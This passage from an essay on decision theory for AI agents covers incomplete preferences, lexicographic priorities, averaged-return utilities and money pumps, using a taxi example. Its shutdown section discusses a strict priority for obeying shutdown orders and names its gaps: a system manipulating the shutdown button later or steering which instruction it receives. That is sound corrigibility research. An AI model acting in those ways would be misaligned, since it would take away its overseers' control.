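$$u(X^-) \ge u(Y) \ge u(X) > u(X^-)$$

which is impossible. Yet the taxi has lost nothing, because it never gave up one of these rides for another.

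The reply depends on the choices being unrelated. If the operator adds up the rewards, the first two rides give (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4), whereas taking Y first and X second would have given (4, 4). A taxi that foresaw both choices and cared about the total would have avoided the lower total. By the convexity argument, if the taxi can randomize and cares only about expected totals, any undominated plan for the whole period maximizes some weighted sum of them. Over that period, the taxi looks as if it had picked fixed weights at random and kept to them. The longer the period it plans for, the less an observer will see of the gaps in its preferences. So Wentworth is largely right about a single run.

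Even so, the gaps affect what an observer can predict. Before the taxi chooses a plan, an observer who knows its range of weights can tell which plans are possible, but not which one it will follow. If someone improves X slightly before the taxi plans, Y is still an acceptable choice, whereas a taxi that had been indifferent between X and Y would always choose X. Under the shutdown proposal, the system therefore has no reason at the planning stage to give anything up for a different shutdown time. Petersen concedes that this isn't enough to make a system safe to shut down, and that he hasn't worked out how his rule combines with Thornley's other requirements.

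Someone who assumes complete preferences may mistake the taxi's three choices for errors. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a similar result about a machine that learns what a person wants from her choices. If she has to choose between options she can't compare, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and the machine will infer that she is irrational. Benavoli and colleagues note that developers often train language models on such forced choices, where a person must say which of two answers is better.

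### Rationality, memory and precaution

Thornley's and Petersen's rules both violate decision-tree separability, because they let options that are now out of reach affect the choice. A taxi that has Y may accept X⁻ if it began with Y, but not if it gave up X to get Y. Anyone who accepts separability, as Gustafsson does, will consider this irrational. But unlike the resolute job candidate, the taxi never acts against its current preferences. It has no preference between Y and X⁻, and uses its history to choose between them. As with resolute choice, the separability objection concerns rationality and doesn't help predict what a taxi built this way will do.

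The taxi has to store the options it has turned down, or at least those that no later option has beaten, and compare each new offer with them. It could save most of this effort by choosing a single weight at the start, say 0.45, and using it for every decision. It would then swap X for Y and refuse X⁻, and it would have to remember only the weight. As long as it kept that weight, it would be maximizing a fixed weighted sum. Behaving as if the gap didn't exist would thus let the taxi avoid the pump with less memory, which is a reason to expect some systems to lose their gaps even though nothing forces them to.

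Gustafsson also argues for completeness. He accepts that the simple pump is non-forcing, but builds a forcing one using a principle of precaution. Roughly, an agent should avoid a situation where it could later make itself worse off than it is now and has no prospect of making itself better off. By this principle, the taxi shouldn't swap X for Y when it knows an offer of X⁻ will come next, because it might end up with X⁻ and can't end up with anything better than X.

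But the taxi also makes the later choice. It can swap X for Y and then keep Y, and neither step goes against its preferences. Precaution makes sense for someone who can't rely on their own later choices, but a taxi that reliably follows Thornley's rule doesn't need it. Precaution therefore seems too strong as a principle of rationality. It has more force as a warning to engineers, because a system could end up with X⁻ if its memory is erased between the two offers, or if its later decisions come from a separate program with no record of the earlier ones.

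## Do strict priorities between objectives escape scalar utility?

A taxi with strict priorities can resolve every trade-off, including those that a taxi with preference gaps cannot. It always picks the safer option and considers speed only when two options are exactly equally safe. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter counts only if the first letters match. No ordinary utility function fits these preferences, and an agent can hold them without exposing itself to a sure loss. In practice, though, two options are almost never exactly equally safe, so the lower priorities rarely affect the taxi's choices.

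### An infinitely bad outcome

Suppose the taxi prefers arriving early to arriving on time, but won't accept any risk of a crash to do so. It is offered a gamble that gives an early arrival with probability $p$ and a crash otherwise. The gamble is better than a certain on-time arrival if $p = 1$, but worse at every lower $p$, even 0.999999. Continuity requires some $p$ at which the two options are equally good, so the taxi's preferences violate it.

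A utility function would have to make the crash bad enough that

$$p\,u(\text{early}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{crash}) < u(\text{on time}) \quad \text{for every } p < 1$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the left side approaches $u(\text{early})$, which is higher than $u(\text{on time})$. So no finite utility for the crash is low enough to keep the left side below $u(\text{on time})$ for every $p < 1$.

The taxi still satisfies the other three axioms. It satisfies independence for much the same reason as the taxi with preference gaps did. Mixing a third option into two others doesn't change the first objective on which those two differ, or which of them does better on it.

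By Hausner's 1954 theorem, an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there is a list of utilities $u_1, \dots, u_d$ such that

$$A \succsim B \iff (\mathbb{E}_A[u_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}_A[u_d]) \ge_{\text{lex}} (\mathbb{E}_B[u_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}_B[u_d])$$

The symbol $\ge_{\text{lex}}$ means that the first entry where the lists differ decides the comparison. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and the result is the vNM theorem. Shakerinava and colleagues state the lexicographic theorem for finite lists. Nakamura notes that Hausner's axioms in general yield an infinite list, though a finite one is enough if there are finitely many outcomes.

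*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives the hierarchy by sorting the intervals between better and worse options into classes and giving each class its own utility. Roughly, the step from late to on time and the step from on time to early belong to the same class, because at some odds a chance of gaining one makes up for the risk of losing the other. The step from a crash to a late arrival belongs to a higher class, because no chance of arriving earlier makes up for any added risk of a crash.

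The utilities in the list are not unique. Adding a multiple of the taxi's safety utility to its speed utility changes none of its preferences, because speed counts only when safety is tied. So there is no fact about how many minutes a unit of safety is worth to this taxi.

An agent can have strict priorities and also leave some pairs of options unranked. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves that preferences satisfying a strong form of independence have a vector-valued representation even without completeness or continuity.

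A single utility can even represent the list if it can take infinite values. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, shows that one expected utility can represent preferences over outcomes when some are infinitely better than ordinary ones, such as salvation in Pascal's wager. Its values are hyperreals, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinite and infinitesimal ones. The taxi could likewise put an infinite weight on safety and add its utility from speed. Whether it then counts as a scalar utility maximizer is mostly a question of definition, because no finite gain in speed offsets any loss of safety under either description.

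### Priorities over a whole run

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how many utilities an agent needs, or how they build up over a run. Shakerinava and colleagues answer both questions for an agent with one infinitely bad outcome. Their "Safety First" axiom requires any lottery with a positive chance of that outcome, however small, to be worse than every safe lottery. They assume that continuity holds among safe outcomes and that the other three vNM axioms hold throughout. Two numbers are then enough. If a lottery is safe with probability $\alpha$, and $v$ is its expected utility given that it is safe, its pair is

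$$(\alpha - 1,\; \alpha v)$$

The agent first compares the lotteries' probabilities of safety. If these are equal, $\alpha$ is the same for both, so the second entry ranks the lotteries by expected utility given safety.

For runs with many steps, they add an axiom of memorylessness, by which past events don't change how the agent ranks what may come next, unless an event ends the run. Let $S$ be the probability that the rest of the run is safe and $W$ the second entry of its pair. Putting a safe event with reward $r$ before the rest of the run gives

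$$S_{\text{new}} = S, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = S\,r + \gamma W$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive multiplier that can depend on the event. A crash ends the run with $S = 0$ and $W = 0$.

Suppose the taxi earns 2 for a fast stretch of road, and the rest of the ride has a 90% chance of ending safely and earns 10 if it does. Then $S = 0.9$ and $W = 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. With $\gamma = 1$, the new second entry is $0.9 \times 2 + 9 = 10.8$, which equals $0.9 \times (2 + 10)$. The fast stretch counts only in the 90% of cases that end safely, because a crash cancels everything the taxi earned before it.

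Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is optimal from every starting point. They begin with the top objective. By the standard theorem for scalar rewards, a policy is optimal for that objective exactly when it always picks an action with the highest value on it, so they delete all other actions. Every remaining policy is equally good on the top objective, so the next objective becomes an ordinary scalar problem over the remaining actions, and they repeat the step down the list. An agent that maximizes one reward subject to a limit on another has no such guarantee and may need to randomize.

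The proof assumes that every step multiplies the future value of each objective by a factor below 1, but the safety formula doesn't discount $S$, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the paper's main example. This gap doesn't matter if every ride ends within a fixed number of steps and the state includes the number of steps left, because the taxi can then plan backward from the end without discounting.

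### Imitation by a large penalty

Engineers often try to get the same behavior from a single reward by attaching a large penalty to unsafe actions. Suppose the taxi maximizes $R + \lambda S$, where $R$ is its reward for speed, $S$ is now a safety score and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of lost safety. The safer of two options always wins if

$$\lambda > \frac{\text{largest difference in reward}}{\text{smallest nonzero difference in safety}}$$

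If rewards differ by at most 100 and safety by at least 0.1, any penalty above 1,000 is large enough to keep safety first. If safety can differ by as little as 0.001, the penalty must exceed 100,000. A taxi that can randomize can make the difference in safety arbitrarily small, so no finite penalty is large enough in every case. This agrees with Skalse and Abate's corollary that no single Markov reward reproduces the whole ranking except in degenerate cases.

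In a single known, finite environment, a large enough penalty can still select the same policy as the strict priority, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and so their safety scores have a smallest nonzero difference. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in such cases. Someone who watched the taxi only in that environment couldn't tell a strict priority from a large penalty. They could distinguish the two by testing whether the taxi would accept a large loss of speed for a much smaller safety improvement.

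Very large penalties also make learning difficult. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 100,000 points and one ride in a thousand ends in a crash. The average penalty is 100 points a ride, with a standard deviation of about 3,160. The taxi would need about ten million rides to estimate a policy's average score with a standard error of one point, and a faster route might improve the score by only a few points. Keeping separate scores for safety and speed prevents crashes from adding this noise to the speed estimates. But the taxi then has to establish that two policies are equally safe before speed can affect the choice between them.

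### Ties, noise and tolerance

Exact ties are rare when the taxi has to estimate safety from experience. Suppose two routes each have a 1% chance of a near-miss, and the taxi has driven each of them 10,000 times. It will have seen about 100 near-misses on each, but the two counts will be equal only about 3% of the time. Otherwise one route looks safer by luck, and the taxi takes it, however slow it is. More data makes ties even rarer, with a chance of about 0.3% after a million rides on each route. Real routes also differ at least slightly in how safe they are, so even perfect estimates wouldn't produce many ties.

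The taxi therefore behaves almost as if it maximized safety alone. This reduces its objectives to a single number by ignoring all of them except safety, whereas a weighted sum would balance them. The forum post *VNM expected utility theory* suggests a similar reading of ordinary utility functions, in which vNM indifference means not caring enough to sacrifice any chance of important things. An agent that is indifferent in this sense may still have weaker preferences that its utility function doesn't show.

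An obvious remedy is to treat small differences in safety as ties. Take a tolerance of 0.006 and three routes:

| Route | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.990 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.985 | 2 |
| Fast | 0.980 | 3 |

The slow and medium routes differ in safety by 0.005, which counts as a tie, so the taxi prefers the medium route for its higher reward. For the same reason it prefers the fast route to the medium one. But the slow and fast routes differ by 0.010, more than the tolerance, so it prefers the slow route to the fast one. These preferences are cyclic. If the taxi chooses myopically, it will swap slow for medium, then medium for fast, and then give up half a point of reward to get the slow route back.

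This repair therefore creates a preference cycle, the kind of incoherence most clearly exposed to money pumps. Rounding safety to fixed steps would avoid the cycle, since every option would then have a place in a single order. But rounding would treat 0.9849 and 0.9851 as different if the boundary lay at 0.985, and noise would again determine which side an option landed on.

### How learning algorithms treat ties

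Most lexicographic learning algorithms use some kind of tolerance. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Wray and colleagues' 2015 planning algorithm converges if it may sacrifice an acceptable amount of each objective's value, called slack, for lower-priority objectives.

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) apply a tolerance $\tau$ separately in each state. Their system learns a value for each action on each objective. It keeps the actions whose value on the first objective is within $\tau$ of the best, then filters those the same way by the second objective, and so on through the remaining objectives. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives an algorithm that Gábor and colleagues published in 1998.

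If the system considers all three routes at once, this filter doesn't produce a cycle. The system compares each route with the slow one, which is the safest, keeps slow and medium, and takes medium. But if the slow route closes, it switches to fast, even though it wouldn't have taken the slow route. No utility function over the routes can produce that pattern.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if, among other conditions, $\tau$ is smaller than every difference between the values of two actions in the same state. They call this condition "quite strong", because one usually can't know those differences in advance. Read literally, it also rules out exact ties, since tied actions differ by zero and $\tau$ must be positive. Without ties, the first objective would decide everything. The condition makes more sense if it applies only to nonzero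 differences.

For an arbitrary tolerance, they prove a weaker guarantee. In the long run, the loss on each of the first two objectives is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\tau = 0.006$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to 0.6, which is a very weak guarantee for an objective that runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee is weak because the system can use the small tolerance again at every step.

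Their other method adjusts the policy directly. It improves the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, and is designed to keep the first within a shrinking tolerance of the level it has already reached. If safety falls below that level, the method puts more weight on safety until it recovers. Each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives, but the weights change during training, so the engineers don't have to guess a large enough penalty beforehand. The priority applies to the final policy, and Skalse and colleagues don't promise that the system will behave safely while it learns.

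Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, are more critical of earlier work. They describe the few existing approaches as heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation, the formula behind dynamic programming, doesn't apply to them. Some, they add, fail even to reach the goal. Their own method uses a Lexicographic Projection Algorithm to optimize the policy directly, which they say has the potential to fix these problems. Their criticism doesn't contradict Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem, which covers strict priorities without thresholds. Thresholds seem to cause much of the trouble, as they did in Space Traders, where an agent that chose state by state used up its allowance of risk on the wrong leg.

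### The pump for continuity

To apply Gustafsson's near-pump for continuity, suppose the taxi has a job that goes well with probability $q$ and otherwise ends in a crash. An exploiter offers to remove the risk if the taxi arrives five minutes later. A taxi that puts safety strictly first accepts, however close $q$ is to 1. Gustafsson thinks this comes arbitrarily close to giving up five minutes for something the taxi already had.

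"Arbitrarily close" is weaker than a sure loss, so he needs a new principle that forbids paying a fixed amount for a vanishingly small change in the odds. He grants that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind his other pumps. He also mentions Stochastic Leximin, a rule that compares lotteries by their chance of the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. It violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no exploiter can pump an agent who follows it into a sure loss.

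The taxi's defender can reply that the trade was worthwhile, because the taxi values a lower risk of a crash more than any amount of time. Gustafsson answers that the taxi should then be willing to accept any finite loss for any reduction in risk, which he calls fanatic. But he concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify this, and that his argument seems compelling for agents without such differences. The taxi treats a crash as infinitely worse than a delay, so the argument gives it no reason to change, although it may give its designers a good reason not to build it that way.

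The taxi is safe from sure losses. It ranks all lotteries in a single order, so a series of swaps that it strictly prefers can't bring it back to where it started. Its preferences also satisfy independence, so the plan that looks best at the start still looks best at each later choice. It needs no special rule, such as being resolute or keeping a record of the options it has turned down. The first premise of the coherence argument therefore fails for continuity as well as for completeness.

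The taxi's owner may still lose a lot, because anyone who can create small risks, or convince the taxi that they exist, can charge it almost anything to remove them.

### Priority for shutdown instructions

Benavoli and colleagues propose a strict priority to make an AI system obey instructions about shutting down. In their model, the system chooses both how to do its task and whether to shut down, and a human has told it either to shut down or to stay on. They want the system never to block a shutdown the human ordered or cause one the human didn't. They also want its preferences about tasks to be independent of its preferences about shutting down.

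Under the last requirement, the system's utility is the sum of two parts, one for shutting down or staying on and one for the task. Benavoli and colleagues prove that the system can meet the other two requirements only if the first part depends on the instruction. If the first part is always higher for staying on, the system will block shutdowns, and if it is always higher for shutting down, the system will cause them. So Benavoli and colleagues give the system a bonus for doing whichever the human asked.

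The bonus has to exceed anything the system could gain on its tasks by disobeying. If each task is worth between 0 and 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks require a bonus above 30. Because the required bonus grows with the number of tasks, no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 8, so the total would no longer rank a good way of doing a task above a bad one.

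Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a pair of utilities. The first is 1 for obeying the instruction and 0 for disobeying, and the second is the value of the tasks. Any obedient plan ranks above any disobedient one, however many tasks there are, and the system still ranks obedient plans by how well they do the tasks. They recommend building this structure in and learning only the task utilities from human preferences. If the training data don't record which instruction the human gave, a system that has to learn everything will learn to prefer shutting down or staying on according to which one people preferred more often.

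If outcomes are certain, a single utility can produce the same ranking without an infinite bonus. Let $t \ge 0$ be the total value of the tasks, and give each plan a score of $t/(1+t)$, plus 1 if it obeys. Disobedient plans then score below 1 and obedient plans score at least 1, however large $t$ is. But this score changes how the system treats risk. The system prefers a certain total of 1, which scores 0.5 before the bonus, to a coin flip between 0 and 3, which averages 0.375. It would also accept a small chance of disobeying in exchange for a large enough gain on its tasks. The case for a strict priority therefore depends on how the system should choose under risk.

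Strict priorities are also hardest to use under risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a robot whose top priority was "do not kill" might refuse to fetch a coffee by car. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for the consequences, for example by having a qualified pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Ties are also common in their model. The system chooses whether to obey, so all obedient plans score exactly 1 on the first utility, and the second can be used to choose between them.

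Those ties would disappear if the system's actions affected only the probability of obeying. It might then use all its resources to make its off switch very slightly more reliable. The model also takes the instruction as given, so it doesn't cover a system that acts early to influence which instruction it will receive. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and therefore the possibility that a system would give something up now to be able to manipulate the shutdown button later. They also leave for future work how to implement the two-part utility in a real system.

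## What goes wrong when utility is applied to average returns?

A taxi with strict priorities gives up continuity and keeps independence. An agent that averages its returns before judging them can do the reverse. The literature calls this criterion scalarised expected returns (SER), and Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, describe it as perhaps the most common way to use a utility function with several rewards. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes

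$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid \pi]) = u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)$$

If $u$ is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the agent averages before or after applying it. For other utility functions the order can matter a great deal. Suppose the taxi's utility is the smaller of its two expected returns:

| Option | Expected returns | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| X | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Y | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Z | (1, 1) | 1 |
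| Fair coin between X and Y | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Fair coin between Z and Y | (0.5, 2.5) | 0.5 |

These numbers violate independence:

1. Z is worth 1 and X is worth 0, so the taxi prefers Z to X.
2. Now mix each of them with Y at even odds. By independence, the taxi should prefer the mix that contains Z.
3. The mix of Z and Y is worth 0.5.
4. The mix of X and Y is worth 2, so the taxi prefers the mix that contains X.

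The taxi's preference reverses completely, which violates even the weaker form of independence, the one whose money pump doesn't rely on completeness.

The taxi also prefers the coin flip to either of its possible outcomes, which violates independence. If an agent considers A at least as good as B, independence requires it to keep that ranking when each is mixed with A in the same proportion. Mixing A with A gives A, and mixing B with A gives a gamble between A and B, so the agent must consider A at least as good as the gamble.

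### A loss whichever way the coin lands

Suppose a dispatcher lets the taxi choose, for free, between Z and a fair coin flip that gives it X or Y. The taxi chooses the coin flip because it values the flip at 2 and Z at 1. If it gets X, it holds (4, 0), which it values at 0, so it accepts when the dispatcher offers (0.9, 0.9) in exchange. If it gets Y, it accepts the same offer for the same reason. Either way it ends up with (0.9, 0.9), when it could have had Z, which is better on both objectives.

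The taxi strictly prefers each of these choices to the alternative, so this money pump is harder to dismiss than the non-forcing one against preference gaps.

A taxi that knows about the offers in advance can compare whole plans:

| Plan | Expected returns | Utility at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Take Z | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Toss the coin and keep the result | (2, 2) | 2 |
| Toss the coin and always swap | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 |
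| Toss the coin and swap only X | (0.45, 2.45) | 0.45 |
| Toss the coin and swap only Y | (2.45, 0.45) | 0.45 |

A resolute taxi picks the plan worth 2 and sticks to it. If the coin gives it X, it still counts the half chance it had of getting Y. Keeping X then gives an average return of (2, 2), while swapping X would give (0.45, 2.45). So it refuses the swap and the pump fails.

The drawback is that the taxi ends every run with zero on one objective, after rejecting an offer it would have accepted if it had been given X outright. It also has to remember the odds of past gambles and what the other outcome would have yielded.

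The taxi even has to know what it would have done on the other branch. If it believes that it would have swapped Y, then keeping X is worth 0.45 and swapping X is worth 0.9, so swapping becomes better. "Always keep" and "always swap" are both self-consistent. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* discusses this dependence and contrasts the usual form of resolute choice, in which the agent treats its choices on the other branches as fixed, with a new method that it calls strategic updating. A taxi can avoid the difficulty by choosing its plan at the start and writing it down. If it tries to reconstruct the plan afterwards, it may settle on the wrong one.

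A taxi that uses backward induction foresees that it will swap whatever the coin gives it. The coin is then worth only 0.9, so the taxi takes Z. It avoids the dominated result but gives up an available option that it values twice as highly.

The dispatcher can also exploit this taxi, in Gustafsson's sense, by offering to withdraw the later swaps, which the taxi would otherwise accept, in return for half a unit of each objective. The taxi accepts the offer because the coin after this deduction averages (1.5, 1.5), which beats Z. It ends up with (3.5, −0.5) or (−0.5, 3.5), when it could have had (4, 0) or (0, 4) by turning down the offer and refusing the swaps.

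The coherence argument is stronger for independence than for completeness or continuity. Taxis with preference gaps or strict priorities can avoid sure losses without acting against their preferences, but this taxi can't, unless it has a good reason to care about what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

### When the other rides really happen

One such reason is that the taxi will make the same choice many times. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes many videos every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay more than about any single video. They contrast this with a patient who will undergo a treatment only once and so has no use for the average result of many treatments.

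The difference between one run and many is easy to work out for the taxi. Suppose its operator judges a whole series of rides by the worse of the two totals, and the taxi tosses a new coin before each ride. Dividing the expected worse total by the number of rides gives:

| Number of rides | Tossing a coin each time | Choosing Z each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1 |
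| 1,000 | 1.95 | 1 |

With more rides, the coin's value approaches 2, which is its value under SER from the start. This operator can't be exploited by the pump, because when the taxi gets X from the coin, the extra timeliness will balance the extra energy saved on some other ride, so X isn't worth 0. Over 1,000 rides, always swapping would give a total of 900, while keeping the coin's results would give about 1,950.

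But this operator doesn't violate independence either. He applies an ordinary utility function to the year's totals and ranks gambles over those totals by expected utility. When SER is a shortcut for judging a long series of runs, it closely approximates a scalar-utility representation in which the outcomes are whole years. This makes it a much weaker exception to the coherence argument.

The approximation also depends on outcomes averaging out across rides. Suppose the taxi tosses one coin on January 1 and follows it all year. Each ride still has expected returns of (2, 2), so SER ranks this as highly as a new toss for every ride. But one objective will have a return of zero for the whole year. A software fault that affects every ride in the same way would have a similar effect.

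Some harms also build up over several timescales at once. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share toxic tasks and can be hurt by a month of moderate doses or by one day of high exposure. Averages over many months suit the slowest harms, but a schedule with good averages could still overexpose someone on a single day. Mertens and colleagues argue that the field lacks methods for handling all these timescales together.

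### Fairness between people

A different defense works even for a single run. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond considered someone who has one indivisible good to give to either of two people with equal claims. Many people would rather toss a coin than choose a recipient themselves, even if they don't care which person gets the good. Diamond offered the case as a refutation of Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which ranks the coin toss equally with giving the good directly to either person.

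SER gives the popular answer. If the objectives are the two people's shares, giving the good to one of them produces expected shares of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and tossing the coin produces (½, ½). The smaller expected share is ½ with the coin toss and 0 without it.

As in the taxi example, the trouble starts once the coin has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson study a version with three people in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. A decision-maker can give the good to the first person, or toss a coin to decide which of the other two receives it, in which case the recipient bears a small cost. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. After the toss there are no chances left to spread, so she would rather give the good to the first person and avoid the cost. If she foresees this and reasons backward, she won't toss the coin.

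Bradley and Stefánsson think this conclusion is too pessimistic, since people toss coins to settle such matters all the time and then abide by the result. They explain this by supposing that having a chance is a benefit in itself, even to the person who loses. Ignoring the result would destroy that benefit, so the decision-maker has a reason, at the moment of choice, to do what she planned.

Their account also answers the old puzzle of why, if tossing the coin was the best choice before, the decision-maker shouldn't toss it again after it lands. Suppose heads gives the good to Bobbie and tails gives it to Gina, and the decision-maker tosses again only after heads. Bobbie's overall chance falls to a quarter and Gina's rises to three quarters, so the second toss removes the equal chances that the first toss was meant to give.

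This is a good defense of a machine that divides something between people, but a weak defense of the taxi. Timeliness and energy are not people, so neither can benefit from a fair chance or be wronged if the taxi ignores the coin.

Bradley and Stefánsson don't defend sticking to the plan in every case, either. In a parallel case about bets with unknown odds, they think a resolute agent would be ignoring information that changes its situation.

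### Machina and Hammond

The economist Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gave a more general defense that doesn't depend on fairness. He argued that an agent that violates independence has consumed the risks it has already run, but that those risks can still be relevant to its later choices, just as what someone has already eaten can reasonably affect what they order next.

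For the taxi, this means valuing each option together with the risk that preceded it. After the coin gives it X, it should value an option $O$ at

$$u\!\left(\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G} \mid O] + \tfrac12\,(0,4)\right)$$

which is 2 for keeping X and 0.45 for the swap. On this view the taxi isn't gritting its teeth and acting against its preferences when it keeps X, because these are its preferences. The pump worked only because the taxi switched to valuing X as if it had never tossed a coin.

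Peter Hammond, also an economist, argued in the 1980s that such preferences can't govern behavior in a sensible way, and Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, returns to the subject. His argument concerns how an agent behaves in every possible finite decision tree, a diagram of the choices and chance events that it could face. Take two trees, with any options A, B and C, where the agent prefers A to B:

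- In the first tree, chance moves first. With probability $p$ the agent gets to choose between A and B, and otherwise it gets C.
- In the second tree, the agent moves first and chooses between the gamble $pA + (1-p)C$ and the gamble $pB + (1-p)C$.

Hammond requires the agent to behave in any remaining part of a tree just as it would if that part were the whole tree. So if the agent gets to choose in the first tree, it takes A. He also requires that behavior depend only on the consequences available, however the tree arranges them. Both trees offer the same two gambles, so in the second tree the agent must choose the one that contains A. Choosing this way satisfies independence, and with continuity added, the agent must maximize expected utility.

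The SER taxi fails this test with A = Z, B = X, C = Y and even odds. In the first tree, it takes Z when it gets the choice, so it ends up with a gamble worth 0.5. In the second tree, it takes the gamble between X and Y, which is worth 2.

The reasoning is valid, so a defender of SER has to reject one of the two requirements. A resolute taxi rejects the one about remaining parts of a tree, and a taxi that uses backward induction rejects the one about the tree's arrangement. Machina replies, in effect, that the first requirement assumes what Hammond wants to prove, because an agent that meets it must ignore past risks. This objection has some merit, since the requirement is much the same as the separability assumption behind money pumps, and anyone who cares about past risks will deny it from the start.

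Bradley and Stefánsson also mention the option of including the chances in the descriptions of the outcomes. "X after a fair toss" and "X with no toss" then count as different outcomes, and the decision-maker can satisfy Hammond's requirements, at least formally. But the same freedom to redescribe outcomes lets almost any behavior fit some utility function.

Whether the dispatcher's pump works on a machine depends partly on how the machine is engineered. A system that computes a complete policy in advance and follows it will keep X because the policy specifies that action, so it needs no theory of past risks. A system that chooses each action afresh from its current situation will swap, unless its designers make it keep track of the risks it has run. If the designers judge policies by average returns but let the system plan in this second way, the pump will work.

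### Constraints on averages

Engineers often use SER without calling it that. In a constrained decision process, the agent maximizes the expected return on one objective while keeping the expected returns on the others above fixed levels:

$$\max_\pi V_0^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^\pi \ge \theta_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

For the taxi, $V_0$ might be timeliness and $\theta_1$ a minimum level of safety. Because the constraints apply to averages, the constrained objective is a utility function of expected returns that drops sharply where a policy violates a constraint.

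Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show that such an agent can violate both independence and continuity. The agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time, and there are four possible histories:

| History | Main return | Constrained return |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants the highest average main return, provided that the constrained return averages at least 0. It prefers any gamble that meets this limit to any that doesn't.

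Let A be an even gamble between RL and RR, which averages (0.5, 0), and let B be LL, which gives (1, −1). A meets the limit and B doesn't, so the agent prefers A. Mixing each at even odds with RR, which gives (0, 1), produces averages of (0.25, 0.5) for A and (0.5, 0) for B. Both mixes meet the limit, and the mix with B has the higher main return, so the preference reverses. This happens because RR's surplus on the constrained return brings B up to the limit, which A already met.

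In their example against continuity, Bowling and colleagues treat RR as a history that breaks the limit, but RR satisfies the limit under their own payoffs. The example works if LL replaces RR in that role. Let A be as before, at (0.5, 0), let B be an even gamble between LR and RR, at (0, 0), and let C be LL, at (1, −1). The agent prefers A to B and B to C, so continuity requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. But A's constrained return is exactly 0, so any chance of C, however small, pushes the average below 0 and makes the gamble worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, and continuity fails.

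The taxi whose utility is the smaller expected return has no such jump, because its utility changes continuously with the odds. A designer can restore continuity in the other case by replacing the hard limit with a penalty that grows as the average falls further below the limit. The agent would still apply utility to average returns, so it could still violate independence.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

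With a single Markov reward and finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under SER or a constraint, a randomized policy can do better than every deterministic one. In an example from *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026), the agent maximizes the product of expected returns. (The paper uses the sum of logarithms, which ranks policies in the same order.) The best single action gives a product of 16, and two others give 9 each, but an even mix of those two gives 25.

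Deterministic policies achieve the corners of the convex set of achievable expected returns. At least one corner always maximizes a weighted sum, but a curved utility can reach its maximum partway along an edge, at a point that only a mixture of policies can achieve. The smaller-return rule, for example, reaches its maximum at (2, 2).

Kim and colleagues point out that an agent can't judge its actions one state at a time, because the contribution of any action depends on the average returns of the whole policy. For example, a fast ride is valuable if the taxi's policy is slow on average, but adds nothing to the smaller return if the policy is already fast.

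*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives an example in which the best policy also depends on where the agent is likely to start. There are two states, left and right, and only the first step counts. An agent that starts on the right gets 1 on both the main and the constrained objective. An agent that starts on the left can stay and get 0 on both, or move right and get 1 on the main objective and −1 on the constrained one. The constrained return must average at least 0.

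Starting on the right therefore builds up credit that the agent can spend when it starts on the left. If it starts on the left with probability $\beta$, which is at least ½, its best policy is to stay there with probability

$$p^* = \frac{2\beta - 1}{\beta}$$

The agent always moves when $\beta$ = 0.5, stays with probability ⅔ when $\beta$ = 0.75, and always stays when $\beta$ = 1. At $\beta$ = 0.75, the policy earns 0.5 on the main objective. Always staying would earn only 0.25, and always moving would break the constraint.

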